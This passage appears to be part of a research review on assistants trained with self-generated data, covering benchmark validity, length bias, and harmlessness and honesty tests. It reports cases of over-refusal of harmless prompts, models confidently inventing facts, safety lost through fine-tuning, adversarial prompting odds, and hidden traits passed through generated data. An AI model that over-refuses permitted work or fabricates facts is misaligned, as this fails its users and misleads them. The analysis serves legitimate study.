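*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) separates training that makes accessible behavior more likely from training that expands what a model can do, and argues that the training method alone doesn't determine which has happened. Good demonstrations can teach a model something it would never have produced, while reinforcement learning may only strengthen existing behavior. Raghavendra and colleagues' math results could fit either description. Wen and colleagues cite research in which base models matched or outperformed their post-trained versions when given enough attempts at each problem. In such cases, training would mostly help a model reliably solve problems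 it could already solve occasionally.

### Assistant text in pretraining data

All these experiments assume that a base model's training data contains no examples of assistant behavior. That was a fair assumption for GPT-3, which dates from 2020. Meta released LLaMA less than three months after ChatGPT appeared, so LLaMA's training data can't have included much of the chatbot output that people later posted online.

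The assumption has since become harder to defend. In 2024, Hewitt and colleagues described instruction tuning during pretraining as increasingly common. They couldn't be sure Meta hadn't done this with Llama 2, so they repeated their experiments on OLMo, whose developers had not intentionally included instruction data. The results were similar, so deliberate instruction data probably doesn't explain them, though OLMo's training data could still have included chatbot conversations by accident.

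By 2026, some researchers were deliberately adding such material, as in *FineInstructions*. Zhang and colleagues describe other projects that train models, before the usual post-training, on documents explaining how an assistant should behave and why.

A recent base model's pretraining data may include thousands of polite, structured answers from assistants trained on human feedback. If a few examples then turn the model into a good assistant, they may only be eliciting behavior it already learned from those answers, and counting only the examples as human input omits the earlier feedback. This resembles distillation, except that the teacher's answers are mixed into the pretraining data and nobody records how many there were.

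Zhao and colleagues' scores are consistent with this but don't prove it. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 scored 6.25 on MT-Bench's first turn with no examples, higher than the 5.75 that the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 scored with URIAL. But Llama 3.1 is also a stronger model in general, so its higher score may have nothing to do with chatbot text.

The same doubt applies to ICM's assistant. Wen and colleagues point out that their preference data was not in Claude 4 Sonnet's pretraining corpus, so the model could not have memorized the examples, but it may still have learned how assistants generally behave. Self-Instruct and Dromedary remain better tests of starting "from scratch," even though newer methods produce better assistants. A clean test today would need a base model whose training data is fully documented and contains no assistant text.

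### Labor saved and decisions moved

Developers have replaced a lot of human labor. NVIDIA's technical report on Nemotron-4 340B (2024) gives an unusually clear breakdown for a large model. Models generated over 98% of the data used for instruction tuning and preference training, and people annotated only about 20,000 examples. Half of these were used for instruction tuning and half for the reward model and preference training. Because the reward model then helped select the synthetic data, the human annotations had more influence than their share of under 2% might suggest. SIGMA's own training set contains no human-annotated data.

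People still have to decide how an assistant should behave, but these methods move those decisions into a few pages of seeds, principles and tests. A contractor who mislabels one comparison does little harm, and other contractors may outvote the mistake. A badly worded principle has no such check, and all of Dromedary's principles were in the prompt for every answer in its first training set. Sun and colleagues thought that such a small amount of text deserved thorough examination.

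A short text is easier to inspect than several hundred thousand preference labels. Anyone can read SIGMA's Model Spec and object that it puts safety ahead of ethics, while finding out what InstructGPT's contractors collectively preferred is much harder. But a short text also leaves gaps, and the model's existing tendencies fill them. ICM's task description doesn't cover cases where the more honest answer is the less helpful one, so the label depends on how the base model weighs the two.

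Tests can hide such choices when the same team writes both the training material and the test questions, as the Self-Instruct team did. For LIMA, separate groups of authors wrote the training and test prompts, but Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the groups had been in close contact beforehand and that some of their shared assumptions are visible in the data.

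## How helpful the assistants are, and whether the comparisons are valid

Developers usually choose the test questions, the judges and the models their assistant is compared with. These choices can make an assistant look more helpful than it is, and they affected the results for Self-Instruct, Dromedary and Humpback.

### Judges

The two people who rated the answers to Self-Instruct's everyday tasks had also written the tasks. According to *Self-Instruct*, ordinary crowdworkers would struggle to judge answers to some of these tasks, such as writing a program or translating a formula from first-order logic. The raters agreed on standards in advance and had a reference answer for each task. The published scores come from only one rater, but the other's ratings showed the same trends.

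One small group decided what an assistant should be able to do and judged whether it had done it, though knowing the tasks well probably made their ratings more accurate. The same group, with some labmates, wrote the seed tasks. On average, a seed task had a ROUGE-L similarity of 0.34 to its closest match among the everyday test tasks, and 0.21 to its closest match in Super-NaturalInstructions. Neither overlap is large, but the everyday test may have favored the self-instructed model over models trained on research datasets.

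The 5-point gap between the model and InstructGPT-001 also depends on what counts as acceptable. One task asked for examples of what people say when someone arrives safely. The model wrote only "Thank God, I made it," and received a B, which counted as acceptable.

For Dromedary, GPT-4 judged answers to 80 questions. If there are no ties, an assistant has to win about 50 of 80 comparisons before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. *Building Instruction-Tuning Datasets from Human-Written Instructions with Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2025) used MT-Bench, which also has 80 conversations, and averaged the scores of five responses to each request. Averaging reduces the role of luck, but it doesn't make the 80 conversations more representative of what users ask.

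Li and colleagues tested Humpback more thoroughly. GPT-4 judged its answers to AlpacaEval's 805 prompts, and the 29 crowdworkers compared answers to prompts from a collection of 1,130. To qualify, applicants had to agree with the researchers on more than 85% of ten sample comparisons, which four researchers had judged unanimously. This kept out careless raters but also favored people who shared the researchers' taste in answers. The collection included 188 prompts from Open Assistant, the source of Humpback's seed data. That could have helped Humpback against Claude or text-davinci-003, though not against Guanaco, which was trained on data from the same source.

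The crowdworkers' preferences roughly matched GPT-4's, but this doesn't show that the comparisons are valid, because people and GPT-4 both tend to prefer longer answers.

### Length

AlpacaEval did not originally correct for length because people showed a similar preference for longer answers. Once the benchmark had a public leaderboard, however, developers could raise a model's score by making its answers longer.

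*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect of answer length by comparing GPT-4 Turbo with its own ordinary answers. Without a change in prompt, the model would score 50% by definition. Asking it to answer in as much detail as possible raised its win rate to 64.3%, and asking it to be concise lowered the rate to 22.9%.

To correct for this, they estimated what a model's win rate would be if its answers were as long as the reference model's. They fitted the judge's decisions to

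$$P(m\text{ wins}) = \sigma\Big(\theta_m-\theta_b+\phi\tanh\frac{\ell_m-\ell_b}{s}+(\psi_m-\psi_b)\gamma_x\Big),$$

where $m$ is the model being tested and $b$ is the reference model. The difference $\theta_m-\theta_b$ represents their general quality. The next term depends on the lengths of the two answers, $\ell_m$ and $\ell_b$, with $s$ as the standard deviation of the difference and $\phi$ as the strength of the length effect. The last term allows for some requests being harder than others. After fitting the formula, the researchers set the length term to zero and averaged the predictions over all the requests.

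Suppose the quality term is −0.4, $\phi$ is 1, and the last term is zero. If the model's answer is one standard deviation longer than the reference answer, the length term is $\tanh(1)$, or about 0.76. The predicted chance of winning is $\sigma(0.36)$, or 59%. Doubling the extra length raises it only to 64%, because $\tanh$ levels off. Without the length term, the chance is $\sigma(-0.4)$, or 40%, so the model that seemed better than the reference is worse once length is removed.

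After the correction, GPT-4 Turbo scored 51.6% with detailed answers and 41.9% with concise ones, a much smaller gap than before. Across 38 models, the correction also raised the correlation from 0.94 to 0.98 between AlpacaEval's ranking and that of Chatbot Arena, where users vote on anonymous models' answers.

The table shows corrected scores for some of this field's assistants and their rivals. The scores for Alpaca and Guanaco come from Dubois and colleagues, those for Open Assistant and LLaMA-2-Chat from a July 2024 snapshot in Klu's *What is AlpacaEval?*, and Humpback's from Zhu and colleagues.

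| Model | Parameters | Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | Corrected for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 7 billion | 2.6% | 5.9% |
| Guanaco | 7 billion | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| Guanaco | 13 billion | 3.5% | 3.0% |
| Open Assistant, instruction-tuned | 33 billion | 4.8% | 9.9% |
| Humpback, built on Llama 2 | 70 billion | 10.1% | 16.3% |
| LLaMA-2-Chat | 70 billion | 13.9% | 14.7% |

Alpaca and the smaller Guanaco started from the same base model. Guanaco scored slightly higher before the correction, but Alpaca's corrected score was twice Guanaco's. These numbers are fragile because a 2.9% win rate is only about 23 wins in 805 comparisons.

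The correction also helped Humpback, which went from almost 4 points behind LLaMA-2-Chat to 1.6 points ahead. That lead is too small to mean much, but Humpback's score clearly doesn't depend on unusually long answers. It remains unclear how much length contributed to Humpback's 12-point lead over the 65-billion-parameter Guanaco on the original AlpacaEval. Chance is unlikely to explain that lead, since *alpaca eval*, the documentation for the benchmark's software, gives Guanaco's score a standard error of only 1.6 points.

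The correction can also remove credit for useful detail. When a user asked what books to buy for a science fiction fan, the model trained only on Humpback's seed data listed ten titles and their authors. Humpback also listed ten books, including six of the same ones, but added a sentence about each. Someone choosing a present would probably find the longer answer more helpful.

A close match with Chatbot Arena also does not prove that a ranking reflects the substance of the answers. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) reports that the Arena's ranking changed after its operators controlled for length and formatting.

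Dromedary's results on the Vicuna questions have no such correction, although correction matters more for them than for Humpback's. This is because GPT-4 graded the answers partly on level of detail, and Sun and colleagues had added verbose cloning specifically to make answers more detailed.

### Style and accuracy

Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) found in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* that raters often approve of answers that are the right length and well organized but wrong. They fine-tuned GPT-2 and LLaMA models on a large collection of ChatGPT's responses, mostly from conversations that users had shared. About 70 crowdworkers then compared the trained models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which was which, and rated around 70% of the imitation answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better.

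The imitation models had learned ChatGPT's style very well. When ChatGPT answered with a list, LLaMA did so 13% of the time before imitation training and 81% afterward. ChatGPT itself used a list again 83% of the time when asked the same question twice. For a question about reinforcement learning, one imitation model copied ChatGPT's format of an overview, a list and a summary, but its explanation was completely wrong.

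Training on the shared conversations did not improve accuracy on any of the benchmarks the researchers used. On Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, accuracy fell:

| Training data | LLaMA, 7 billion parameters | LLaMA, 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17% | 20% |
| Varied ChatGPT responses | 10% | 15% |
| About 6,000 short factual questions and answers from ChatGPT | 22% | 27% |

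ChatGPT scored 31%. The test requires an exact match with a reference answer, so a correct answer in a chatty sentence could fail. Some of the changes may therefore reflect the answers' format rather than the models' knowledge. Even so, the crowdworkers' high ratings were a poor guide to factual accuracy.

Gudibande and colleagues mention Self-Instruct as an example of imitating a stronger model, although only later versions such as Alpaca did that. The difference matters because imitation, they suggest, can teach a model to guess. ChatGPT's answers contain facts that LLaMA hasn't learned, so training on them teaches LLaMA to state things confidently whether or not it has learned them.

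This is less of a problem when a model writes its own training data, since its answers rely on what it has already learned. But a base model also makes things up, and further training can reinforce this tendency, as with Dromedary's invented professor.

Humpback falls somewhere in between, because people wrote its web text, which may contain information that LLaMA had not learned. In the 65-billion-parameter version, accuracy rose from 56.0% to 73.0% on ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions, but fell from 82.8% to 78.9% on PIQA, a test of physical common sense. Humpback's gains are therefore not purely stylistic. However, these tests measure which answer the model assigns the highest probability, not whether it can write a correct one.

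The raters' bias toward style affects the comparisons wherever the training data comes from. In Raghavendra and colleagues' experiment with LIMA's data, most of which people wrote, GPT-4o also preferred the model that got fewer math problems right.

### Wrong answers among the improvements

Li and colleagues include the jogging problem among their examples of how Humpback improved on its seed model, although both models got it wrong. Humpback's method was better, but its answer of 13.33 miles per hour was farther from the correct 8 than the seed model's 4. Dividing 6 miles by 45 minutes gives 0.1333 miles per minute. Humpback should have multiplied that by 60 to get miles per hour, but its answer is what multiplying by 100 would give.

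Another example is a request for instructions to build a steam engine from an empty beer can. The seed model described a device that works by blowing into a straw, which isn't a steam engine. Humpback's answer was more detailed and closer to the request, and it did involve boiling water, but its instructions wouldn't produce a steam engine either. The first step was to drill four holes in the bottom of the can, including one for a cork and one for a straw, and the next was to fill the can with water. The other two holes apparently stayed open, so the water would run out.

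Human raters could easily miss such mistakes. Humpback's crowdworkers saw two answers and the question "Which answer satisfies your need?" A rater who isn't planning to build a steam engine has little reason to check where the holes are. Gudibande and colleagues left programming questions out of their human evaluation because crowdworkers couldn't review the answers reliably. Self-Instruct's raters were better able to check answers but less independent.

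### Differences between the models compared

Even a perfect judge can show only which assistant is better, not why. To credit the training data, the models need to be alike in other ways:

| Comparison | Base model and size | Amount of data | Training method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Instruct and GPT-3 trained on research datasets | Same | Similar | Same |
| Self-Instruct and InstructGPT-001 | Apparently the same | Unknown | Similar, details undisclosed |
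| Dromedary and Vicuna | LLaMA, 65 billion and 13 billion parameters | 359,000 answers and 70,000 conversations | Different |
| Dromedary and a 65-billion-parameter Alpaca | Same | 359,000 and 52,000 examples | Similar |
| Humpback and Guanaco | Same | 45,000 and 9,000 examples | Different |
| Humpback's data and seven other datasets | Same | Same at each step of the test | Same |

Dromedary's win over Alpaca on the Vicuna questions is hard to interpret, because Sun and colleagues reused answers that Vicuna's developers had collected from a much smaller Alpaca. For some other tests, they trained their own 65-billion-parameter Alpaca from the same base model as Dromedary. The final Dromedary had no advantage over this version on the helpfulness part of HHH Eval, which has only about 50 multiple-choice questions. Both scored 85%, compared with 83% for the base model.

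The comparison between Humpback and Guanaco is fairer, but the source of the data was not the only difference. Guanaco also trained on later turns of conversations, which AlpacaEval's single requests don't test. Data selection and training methods can also matter. Among models based on the 33-billion-parameter LLaMA, Open Assistant's own instruction-tuned model won 54.97% of comparisons, Guanaco won 65.96%, and Humpback won 79.84%. Guanaco and Open Assistant's model both trained on data from the Open Assistant project, yet they differed by 11 points, almost as much as the 14 points between Guanaco and Humpback.

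Li and colleagues ran the best-controlled comparisons, scaling tests on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA in which Humpback's data brought the fastest improvement. For each amount of data, they trained for the same number of steps whatever the source. GPT-4 was the judge, and it had helped write some of the competing datasets, so any bias toward its own style should have worked against Humpback.

Gudibande and colleagues found that adding more ChatGPT data hardly changed their models' ratings, while using a larger base model raised them steadily. Dromedary's lead over smaller LLaMA models on reasoning questions may therefore have little to do with its principles.

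### Recent comparisons with the same base model

Researchers now control for the base model more often, but many compare one kind of machine-made data with another. *REFINE-AF* (2025) compares its method with Self-Instruct on three base models, using 15,000 instructions for each method. This comparison can show which method works better, but not whether either works as well as human-written data.

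*Evolution without Large Models* (2025) trains Qwen-1.8B and Gemma-2B on 20,000 examples from each of several sources, including Alpaca and WizardLM. Its own data comes from Zephyr-7B-Beta or Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which are already assistants and are larger than the models they train. The paper therefore compares data from a small teacher with data from larger ones, and none of the models learns from its own output.

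The tightly controlled experiments in *FineInstructions* show that a dataset's measured value can depend on the test. A model trained on a different set of machine-made questions and answers scored about 3 points higher on MixEval than a model trained on the original documents. But on AlpacaEval, the model trained on those questions and answers lost to the FineInstructions model 76.1% of the time, while the document-trained model lost 63.6% of the time. Training on the other questions and answers seems to have improved factual accuracy without making open-ended responses more helpful. All the FineInstructions data involved a stronger teacher, so the experiments also test distillation.

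Experiments on the main methods compare self-generated data with the alternatives more directly, and the results differ for instructions, answers and judgments. For instructions, Yu and colleagues found little difference between Self-Instruct prompts and unfiltered prompts from real users. For answers, a stronger model's outputs still worked better than the model's own when Wang and colleagues changed only the outputs in Self-Instruct's data. The evidence that a model's own output can replace human data is strongest for judgments. The ICM assistant did as well as one that differed only in being trained with human preference labels, though a reward model did the scoring.

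### Which helpfulness claims hold up

Self-Instruct's central claim, that training GPT-3 on its own output made it much better at following instructions, is well supported. The result on Super-NaturalInstructions doesn't depend on the authors' ratings, and the trained model's near-tie with the early InstructGPT-001 on that test is also credible.

Humpback was probably more helpful than the other assistants built from LLaMA and Open Assistant data. Both GPT-4 and human raters clearly preferred it to Guanaco, though some of the margin may come from response length, the amount of data or the training method. The evidence that Humpback matched LLaMA-2-Chat is weaker, because which of the two ranks higher depends on the correction for response length.

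The claim that Dromedary is more helpful than text-davinci-003 and Alpaca is the least secure. It is based on GPT-4's judgment of answers to 80 questions, and the comparison neither corrected for answer length nor included another model of the same size built from the same base model.

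## How harmless and honest the assistants are beside RLHF-trained ones

On a short multiple-choice test, Dromedary was much better than its base model at recognizing the less harmful of two answers, and it came close to ChatGPT. Its honesty score on the test was barely different from its base model's. Among the systems of 2022 and 2023, only Constitutional AI had people converse with the assistant and judge how harmless it was compared with one trained with RLHF.

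### The HHH evaluation

Askell and colleagues wrote the 221 comparisons in HHH Eval, each between two responses, with roughly 50 each for helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness and a miscellaneous category. Sun and colleagues presented each pair to Dromedary as an exam question, once in each order, and combined the scores. The prompt included a statement, written in the assistant's voice, that it was ethical and would redirect harmful inquiries. LLaMA received the same prompt, so the statement alone doesn't explain why Dromedary scored higher.

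| Model | Harmless | Honest |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, 65 billion parameters | 71% | 72% |
| Alpaca, 65 billion parameters | 76% | 72% |
| Dromedary | 91% | 74% |
| ChatGPT | 95% | 80% |
| Llama 2, 70 billion parameters | 91% | 77% |
| Llama 2 trained with harmlessness principles | 93% | 79% |
| Llama 2 trained with honesty principles | 91% | 80% |
| LLaMA-2-Chat, 70 billion parameters | 95% | 75% |

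For this test, Sun and colleagues applied SALMON directly to the Llama 2 base model instead of testing Dromedary-2. They used a different list of principles for each version and only 20 to 50 steps of reinforcement learning.

With so few questions, chance has a large effect. If two models score $p_1$ and $p_2$ on $n$ questions each, the 95% margin of error for the gap between them is about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}.$$

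For $n = 50$, this gives:

| Comparison | Gap in points | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Dromedary over LLaMA, harmless | 20 | ±15 |
| Dromedary over Alpaca, harmless | 15 | ±14 |
| ChatGPT over Dromedary, harmless | 4 | ±10 |
| Dromedary over LLaMA, honest | 2 | ±17 |
| ChatGPT over Dromedary, honest | 6 | ±16 |

Dromedary's improvement over LLaMA on harmlessness is very probably real, and its lead over Alpaca is borderline. The other gaps could easily be due to chance. That doesn't make Dromedary as harmless as ChatGPT, since a true difference of 10 points would also fit the data. The 2-point gain in honesty amounts to one question. Even the 6-point gap with ChatGPT would need about 380 honesty questions before it matched its own margin of error. (The models answered the same questions, so a question-by-question comparison might narrow these margins somewhat.)

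The Llama 2 base model scored 91% on harmlessness, as high as Dromedary, without any training to act as an assistant. Harmlessness principles then raised its score by 2 points, which is one more question. Sun and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT and LLaMA-2-Chat did slightly better because of their special safety training, or because SALMON used prompts from ordinary ChatGPT users instead of prompts designed to provoke harm. But the gap is only one question, so it may be due to chance.

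### TruthfulQA

Dromedary's most impressive honesty result was 69% on the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, which Sun and colleagues reported as a record, ahead of GPT-4. But they didn't use the usual scoring method, which compares the probabilities a model assigns to the text of each candidate answer. That method puts a true answer at a disadvantage if a popular misconception sounds more familiar. Sun and colleagues instead asked Dromedary whether each candidate, shown on its own, was true or false, and ranked the candidates by the probability of "true." They took the rival models' scores from OpenAI, so some of Dromedary's lead may come from being asked an easier question.

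In the other version of the test, the model writes its own answer. A separately trained model then judges whether the answer is truthful and whether it is informative, since an answer like "I have no comment" is truthful but not informative.

| Model | Truthful | Truthful and informative |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, 65 billion parameters | 57% | 53% |
| Alpaca, 65 billion parameters | 47% | 47% |
| text-davinci-003 | 60% | 59% |
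| Dromedary | 72% | 61% |
| ChatGPT | 81% | 80% |
| Vicuna, 13 billion parameters | 84% | 84% |
| LLaMA-2-Chat, 70 billion parameters | Not reported | 64% |
| Dromedary-2 before reinforcement learning | 89% | 75% |
| Dromedary-2 | 98% | 84% |

Here Dromedary was well behind the much smaller Vicuna. The 69% and the 61% are consistent because a model can recognize a true statement and still write something false, or avoid the question, when it has to answer unaided. About 11% of Dromedary's answers were truthful but uninformative, while Vicuna had almost none.

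Dromedary-2 and Vicuna each gave truthful and informative answers 84% of the time. About 16% of Vicuna's answers were untruthful, while 2% of Dromedary-2's were untruthful and another 14% were uninformative. Dromedary-2's failures are therefore safer for a user who might act on a false answer. Dromedary-2's 20-point lead over LLaMA-2-Chat is too large to be chance, but Sun and colleagues took LLaMA-2-Chat's score from Meta and warn that Meta's judge may not have been identical to theirs.

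TruthfulQA covers common misconceptions, so a high score says little about obscure facts.

### Constitutional AI in conversation

Bai and colleagues had crowdworkers write one side of a conversation and choose between two models' responses at every turn. They collected 8,135 comparisons for harmlessness and 10,274 for helpfulness across 24 versions of their models. They used these comparisons to calculate Elo scores, where a model with a 100-point lead is preferred about 64% of the time.

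The final Constitutional AI assistants were significantly more harmless than an assistant trained with RLHF on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness. The version trained only to imitate revised answers was less harmless than that RLHF assistant, but more harmless than one trained only for helpfulness. Reinforcement learning with model-generated labels produced the later improvement, and the original Dromedary and Humpback had no such stage.

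The instructions to the crowdworkers favored Constitutional AI. If two responses were equally harmless, workers were supposed to choose one that explained its objection over one that avoided the subject. But the RLHF assistant was trained on earlier labels from workers who had no such instruction and often rewarded evasion. It became more evasive as training continued, and its harmlessness rating fell. It lost partly because workers graded it on different behavior from what it had been trained to produce. An RLHF assistant trained on labels collected under the new instructions might have done just as well, but Bai and colleagues didn't build one.

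The evasiveness of Anthropic's earlier RLHF assistant was a fault, though. When asked why prisons are full of Black and Brown people, it replied, "Sorry, I cannot respond to this content." Asked the same question, Dromedary listed causes including the war on drugs and poor access to lawyers. Bai and colleagues report that their new assistant was almost never evasive.

Bai and colleagues also scored responses individually instead of comparing them head to head. They sampled 256 responses to each of 64 prompts designed to provoke harm, and a model trained on human ratings scored each response from 0 to 4 for harmfulness. Both the RLHF assistant and the Constitutional AI assistants became less harmful during training, while the purely helpful one became more harmful. Because human and model labels both reduced harm, the case for model labels rests more on how the assistant declined a request.

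Direct comparisons with RLHF-trained assistants are still uncommon. A reward model, rather than people, scored the assistant trained with Internal Coherence Maximization. SIGMA's tests did not include an RLHF assistant built from the same base model.

### Humpback's thirty sensitive prompts

Li and colleagues gave Humpback no safety training and did not deliberately include examples of harmful requests in its data, so they tested it on 30 potentially sensitive prompts. It tended to answer cautiously and sometimes refused. Its answers tended to be safer when the prompt included the tag that had marked the seed examples in training. This suggests that Humpback's caution came partly from the Open Assistant responses in its seed data.

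A test of 30 prompts can reveal a model that complies with everything, but it is too small to show that a model is safe. Even if all 30 answers had been harmless, the true rate of harmful answers to similar prompts could have been nearly 10%. Li and colleagues also didn't give the prompts to an RLHF-trained assistant, so the test provides no comparison with one.

Li and colleagues tested bias with CrowS-Pairs, a collection of stereotyped statements in nine categories. Humpback detected the biased statements 60.3% of the time, compared with 50.0% for LLaMA. It improved most on disability (from 45% to 80%) and got worse on gender (from 50.0% to 45.4%). They point out that detecting bias more often doesn't make a model less likely to write something biased.

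### Recognizing a good answer and giving one

The same caution applies to HHH Eval, a multiple-choice test in which the model only has to prefer a harmless answer that somebody has already written. The Llama 2 base model identified the less harmful response 91% of the time, but that doesn't mean it would refuse a dangerous request in a conversation. There it would have to write the harmless answer itself, after a request that makes a harmful continuation more likely.

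In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on 20,000 of Alpaca's examples and tested it with hateful claims. The model generally gave a safe answer when asked whether it thought a claim was true, but it often complied when told to write an argument for the same claim. A test that asked only for its opinions would have made it look much safer than it was.

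Adversarial prompting widens the gap further, because an attacker can try many times and needs only one success. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of success, an attacker who makes 20 attempts has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. Attackers also disguise their requests. Bai and colleagues listed resistance to such attacks as an unsolved problem, even though crowdworkers had found their assistant more harmless on average.

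One of Dromedary's sample answers resembles a refusal but is not a good one. Asked "Can you trust Asians?", Dromedary said it was unable to give a definitive answer, then listed three poll results about Americans' attitudes toward Asians. It had no way to look these figures up, and some or all may be invented. It also did not object to the question's premise. The RLHF-trained text-davinci-003 replied that trust depends on the individual and warned against making assumptions about a whole group.

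### What ordinary instruction data does to refusals

Alpaca did not learn to refuse harmful requests as its teacher, text-davinci-003, did. In one of Sun and colleagues' examples, a user asks how to get into someone else's online accounts. Text-davinci-003 responded that this was illegal, while Alpaca suggested malware and phishing. Bianchi and colleagues tested for the problem more systematically, reading the responses of a model they had trained on Alpaca's data to 50 malicious instructions, and judged 44 unsafe.

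A teacher model has little reason to refuse ordinary instructions, so its answers contain few refusals for a student model to copy. Vicuna's training data, by contrast, included real users' conversations with ChatGPT, and Vicuna picked up some of ChatGPT's refusals. Like Alpaca, a model trained on its own answers to everyday tasks has few refusals to learn from, unless it is given principles or safety examples that cover when to decline.

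Bianchi and colleagues then added safety examples with responses written by GPT-3.5. Mixing 500 to 1,000 of them with the 20,000 ordinary examples made the model much less harmful without noticeably reducing its helpfulness. With 2,000, the model became too cautious and mishandled more than half of 50 harmless prompts that sounded dangerous, such as "Where can I shoot a photo?"

Instruction data can also weaken refusals a model has already learned. *Picky LLMs and Unreliable RMs* (2025) describes earlier experiments in which fine-tuning a safety-trained model on a harmless instruction dataset made it more willing to answer harmful requests. According to *Safety Offset Learning* (2026), Luxi He and colleagues (2024) searched harmless datasets for the examples that most resembled harmful ones in a model's internal calculations, and found that training on them reduced safety. Self-Instruct,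 Dromedary and Humpback started from base models, which had no trained refusals to lose. The risk is greater for a developer who fine-tunes a finished assistant on self-generated tasks.

### Why refusing is easier to learn than being accurate

A model needs little knowledge to refuse a harmful request. It has to recognize that the request is harmful, which base models can often do, and then write one of a few standard replies. Since the same reply suits thousands of requests, a few hundred examples are enough to teach a model to refuse.

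The learning can be shallow, as the photograph question shows. Bianchi and colleagues also found that models trained to refuse questions such as "How do I break into a house?" complied with harmful instructions more often than models trained to refuse instructions such as "Write a step-by-step guide to breaking into a house."

No standard reply can ensure accuracy, because each question requires its own fact and a principle can't supply it. Dromedary's candor principle sets a more modest standard, that the assistant admit when it doesn't know something. But this requires the model to judge its own knowledge, which is harder than judging a request. In the worked example about Zhiqing Sun, the assistant's thoughts, which were written by people, classify Sun as an ordinary person about whom it lacks information, but the model had to make that judgment itself for every other name.

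The final Dromedary invented a biography even for Sun, as did LLaMA, Alpaca and text-davinci-003. Only Vicuna said it couldn't find a well-known person by that name and asked for more context. This is only one question, but it shows that RLHF had not reliably taught text-davinci-003 to admit ignorance either. LLaMA-2-Chat, trained with more than a million preference labels, scored no higher for honesty on HHH Eval than its base model.

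Self-generated training data makes the difficulty worse. A filter or model judge can detect a refusal from the text alone, but checking whether a biography is true requires facts that a model that invented the biography probably lacks. Sun and colleagues suggest giving reward models access to fact-checking tools, which would bring in information from outside the model.

Reinforcement learning raised Dromedary-2's TruthfulQA score for truthful and informative answers from 75% to 84% without a source of new facts. This may be because a large model's training data probably contains both the myth and the correction for many common misconceptions, so a principle that favors honesty can make the model more likely to give the correction.

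### Inherited bias and subliminal learning

When a model writes its own training data, its biases can pass into that data. Sun and colleagues warn that Dromedary may repeat or amplify the biases of LLaMA's pretraining text. A reader can at least check the generated answers for stereotypes.

Cloud and colleagues (2025) described subliminal learning, a route that is harder to inspect. They told a model to love an animal, such as the cat, and had it continue lists of random numbers. A second model trained on those numbers sometimes came to favor the same animal, although the data never mentioned it.

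The effect seems to be fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues studied it in small open models, including Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026). LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them. In one experiment, Qwen mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers about favorite animals before training and in 50.4% afterward. This fell to 12.9% when the researchers removed the standard introduction used in the training prompts. The effect also disappeared when they trained all of the model's weights instead of using LoRA. Cloud and colleagues had also found the effect in OpenAI's models, but OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so LoRA may not explain the effect there.

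Dromedary's training had several of the same features. The model learned from its own prompted answers, and Sun and colleagues used LoRA with a fixed introduction. They didn't test for hidden traits, which Cloud and colleagues described two years later. Filtering the answers for visible faults might not have removed such traits.
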